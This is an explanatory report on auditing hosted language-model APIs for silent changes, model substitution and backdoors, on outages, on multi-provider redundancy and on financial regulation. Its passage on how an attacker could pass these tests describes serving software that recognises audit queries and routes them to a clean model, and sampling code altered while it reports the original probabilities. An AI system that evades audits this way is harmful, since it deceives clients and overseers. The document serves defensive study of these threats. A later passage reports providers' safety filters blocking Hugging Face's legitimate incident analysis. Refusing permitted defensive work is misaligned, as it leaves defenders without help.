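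*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a hosted model without token probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more next tokens are tied as the most likely. Even a small change in the model can break the tie, which shows up in the tokens it returns. The researchers report that this costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

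OpenAI's own labels do not make such tests unnecessary. The company has offered dated names for model versions that are supposed to stay fixed, and an identifier for the system that produced each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request 69,600 times over two months to six OpenAI model names. Even the steadiest dated name returned 37 different identifiers, and the most common of them appeared in only 18.8 per cent of its answers. This doesn't contradict the finding of no suspected changes at OpenAI, because the studies cover different periods and a new identifier may reflect a hardware change that doesn't visibly affect answers. But an alarm triggered by every change of identifier would be useless, and OpenAI has since marked the identifier field as obsolete.

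### Tests for a substituted model

A client may also want to check that it is getting the model it pays for. A provider or gateway can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, and an intruder could send them to a tampered one in the same way. If only a tenth of the answers come from the substitute, the client can't detect the substitution from any single answer.

Honest providers make this harder to detect because they run the same model with different settings. One of these is the temperature, which controls how often the sampling code picks less likely tokens. In *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and scores each answer by how surprising its tokens are:

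*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>t</sub> − *H*<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σ*σ*<sub>t</sub>²).

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the surprise of token *t*, which is higher when the model gives that token a lower probability. *H*<sub>t</sub> is the average surprise under the model's predicted probabilities at that point, and *σ*<sub>t</sub>² is the variance of the surprise. The auditor first adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. Answers that still score above 3 may come from another model. The endpoint fails the audit if it produces more of these answers than legitimate set-ups normally do.

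With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Two older tests detected no substitutions under comparable conditions. However, when answers were long, the test missed the previous release of the claimed model, served from its developer's own platform, at least 93 per cent of the time, even if that release wrote a quarter of the answers. The test also requires the model's weights, so clients can't use it on the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

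*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by asking about obscure facts. Each model has its own stable pattern of right and wrong answers near the edge of its knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions the researchers tried and flagged none of 16 unchanged endpoints. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in commercial use. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, cost about 67 cents once the researchers had recorded its normal answers.

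Substitution is harder to detect when the two models are closely related. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model. Its accuracy test flagged the relay in only 4 per cent of simulations. The study also tested 20 real relays and repeated most of the measurements 11 to 18 days later. Seven of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag, so a client shouldn't rely on one audit.

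The researchers confirmed no malicious additions in the relays' 3,332 answers to ordinary programming and set-up requests, although an attacker might wait for a more valuable conversation. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions or an inflated count, and a client can't tell which from the bill.

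#### How an attacker could pass these tests

Tests for changes in a model can flag a backdoor without finding its trigger, because planting a backdoor in the weights usually also shifts the model's ordinary output probabilities slightly. But a routine update sets off the same alarm. If providers often change models without notice, most alarms will have innocent causes, and clients will learn to ignore them. The tests also need a clean earlier version for comparison, and there is none if the model was poisoned before its release.

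An attacker who alters only the sampling code might leave the returned probabilities unchanged, because the software can report the model's original values and then sample from altered ones. Border inputs would reveal this only if the attacker favoured one of the tied tokens.

An intruder who controls the serving software could also recognise the tests and send them to a clean copy of the model. An hourly request consisting of the letter "x" is easy to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that no set of test questions can expose a provider that has adapted its system to pass them. They recommend making the tests look like normal traffic from varied accounts and places. The alternative is attestation, as with gateways, but it would have to cover the model's weights as well as the code. This would need far more cooperation from providers, which few clients could demand on their own.

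### What outages show about switching

AI services are down often enough for clients to need a plan for outages. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026. The 17 providers that develop large models had 709 disruptions lasting between an hour and a day, averaging about 3.6 hours each. For the average provider, these disruptions took up about 1 per cent of the 650-day study period. The share varied by provider, and some disruptions affected only part of a service.

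Many of these outages began at the provider, but some spread from its suppliers. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud in Virginia disrupted thousands of online services, including the AI search engine Perplexity, for much of a day. The following month, Cloudflare, which passes web traffic to many sites and filters out attacks, failed for several hours. ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for many users, so someone who used one as a backup for the other could have lost both. The cause was an oversized configuration file, though Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack.

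Wu also studied what developers of automated trading programs on Ethereum did while AI services were down. Ethereum is a public blockchain that records when a developer publishes a program and when it trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses publishing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of normal. It was still that low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs that were already running traded as usual.

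If all these developers had switched smoothly to a rival service, there should have been little or no drop. The blockchain doesn't show who uses which AI service, though, so some developers who kept publishing may have switched, and others may never have used AI. The work could also wait a few days, so developers had less reason to switch than a hospital would in the middle of a shift.

Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT in spring 2023 was an earlier natural experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) found no evidence that Italian software developers moved to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in substantial numbers. The main general-purpose rivals weren't yet available in Europe. Clients now have many more alternatives, so the Italian case probably understates how many would switch today.

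Moving work in progress to another service can be difficult, even when one is available. Gateways such as LiteLLM can automatically send a failed request to a second provider (failover), but *ContinuityBench* (2026) points out that they handle each request separately. If only the first provider stored the conversation, the second has to answer from the latest message alone. Applications that send the full conversation with every request avoid this problem, but they still have to adapt their instructions to the new model, which may give wrong or badly formatted answers where the old one's were acceptable.

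Rival providers may also be down at the same time. If three independent providers were each unavailable 1 per cent of the time, all three would be down at once for only about half a minute a year. Yet ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the same morning in September 2026. The three stated causes were different, so this may have been a coincidence. Users leaving one service may also have added to the load on the others, though there is no published evidence of that.

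#### Accidents as evidence about attacks

Accidents can show which services share a supplier, how long repairs take and how much work stops, but they are little help in predicting how often attacks will happen. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), for instance, sorts 156 serious incidents in a large model-serving system into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine and operations, with no category for intrusions.

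Recovery from an attack can also take longer than recovery from an accident. A provider can undo a faulty update by restoring the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but after an intrusion it first has to determine whether that version is clean and whether the intruder still has access. An attacker can also target the backup service at the same time, whereas an accident would affect both services only by chance or through a shared cause.

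### When every hosted provider refuses

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face showed another way clients can lose access to hosted models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records of the intruders' actions with leading commercial language models, which it reached through APIs. The analysis required sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

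Several commercial providers had similar filters, so switching to another one didn't solve the problem. The responders instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attack data, which included stolen credentials, inside the company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Most companies have less computing power than Hugging Face, so they might have to use a smaller model or rent machines in advance. They should also download the model's files beforehand, because the hub might be the service under attack. The case shows that a client may need a different kind of model, not just one from a different company. It is not evidence that filters do more harm than good overall.

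### What a second provider can protect

A second provider helps most during outages. If either provider can do the work and each is unavailable 2 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the customer is without a working provider only 0.04 per cent of the time.

For confidentiality, a second provider makes matters worse. Suppose each also has a 2 per cent chance a year of a break-in that exposes its clients' data. If a hospital gives the same records to both, the chance that at least one exposes them is

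1 − 0.98² = 0.0396,

or 3.96 per cent. The hospital can reduce the added risk by keeping the second provider as a standby that receives records only during an outage. A break-in there would then expose only the records it had received.

Protecting the integrity of answers takes at least three providers if the client wants to keep working when one of them gives bad answers. With two, the client can see that the answers differ but not which is right. With three, it can take the majority. If each has a 2 per cent chance of giving tampered answers, the chance that at least two do so is

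3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12 per cent. The table compares four arrangements, using 2 per cent throughout. The first column gives a share of time, and the other two give the chance that the harm happens at some point in a year.

| Arrangement | No usable answer because of outages | Tampered answers accepted | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two providers, and the client accepts an answer from either | 0.04% | 3.96% | 3.96% |
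| Two providers, and both must agree | 3.96% | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| Three providers, and two must agree | 0.12% | 0.12% | 5.88% |

A majority of three protects well against both outages and tampering, but it nearly triples the risk of exposure and roughly triples the bill. It works best for questions with short, definite answers, such as whether a claim is covered. Three untampered models will rarely write the same summary of a contract, so the client would need another way to decide whether they agree.

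The 0.12 per cent figure also assumes that compromises at the three providers are unrelated. If a tenth of compromises had a cause that affected all three, as in the earlier example of shared weaknesses, the chance of a corrupted majority would rise to about 0.3 per cent. Tampering would still be much less likely to succeed than with a single provider. On the other hand, two compromised providers can outvote the third only if they give the same wrong answer, which is unlikely unless one attacker controls both.

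### Which providers regulators call critical

Few clients could inspect a provider's servers or demand attestation, but a regulator might be able to. The European Union and the United Kingdom both have laws that let financial regulators supervise important technology suppliers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. European supervisors for banking, insurance and securities markets decide which suppliers are critical. The law tells them to consider:

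- how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and size of the firms that use it;
- how important those firms are to the financial system;
- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical functions, including through subcontractors;
- how hard the supplier would be to replace.

These criteria cover much more than market share. Applying the third could reveal that several software vendors depend on the same model, and the fourth is how easily the supplier can be replaced. Once a supplier is on the list, supervisors can demand information from it, inspect it and make recommendations. They can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection. If a supplier ignores a recommendation about a serious risk, national regulators can ultimately tell banks to stop using that supplier.

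Under the UK's simpler test, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators then set and enforce rules for that supplier.

The first EU list of critical providers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which offer AI models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Under the EU rules, a bank therefore has a supervised host if it uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, but not if it buys from OpenAI directly. The UK regime also took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any providers.

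The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, warned in 2024 about dependence on a small number of AI suppliers. In 2025 the Bank of England said that many firms might misjudge risks in the same way if they used the same flawed model. Yao and colleagues report that the European Central Bank has also raised concerns about concentration.

Yao and colleagues also argue that AI rules in the EU, the United States and Singapore rely on manipulation leaving traces in a system's output. Their own attack on the sampling code leaves no such traces. They recommend auditing the software that serves the model and its suppliers. This advice is sensible even if one doubts their case for quantum hardware, because an inspector with access to the provider's code could find tampering that no client could detect from the answers.

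#### Whether designation protects incumbents

Some critics worry that designation would strengthen the providers whose dominance caused concern. Banks might treat it as an endorsement and avoid smaller competitors. A large provider can also afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up that might soon qualify for designation.

Defenders can reply that the duties fall on providers that are already hard to replace, so most start-ups face none of them. The UK rules forbid a designated company from suggesting that its status is a regulator's endorsement. Supervisors can also press for workable exit plans and portable client data, which make it easier to leave a dominant provider.

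The reply is convincing about direct costs but less so about how banks will behave. A cautious purchasing manager may prefer a supervised supplier regardless of what that supplier is allowed to advertise. How much designation entrenches established providers probably depends on whether supervisors test exit plans, for example by having a bank move a real task to another provider for a day.

Neither regime covers companies that supply hospitals or most other clients. Even within finance, both are designed for companies that sell services to regulated firms. A small team that publishes a free gateway on a package registry would probably fall outside both regimes, no matter how many banks had installed its software.
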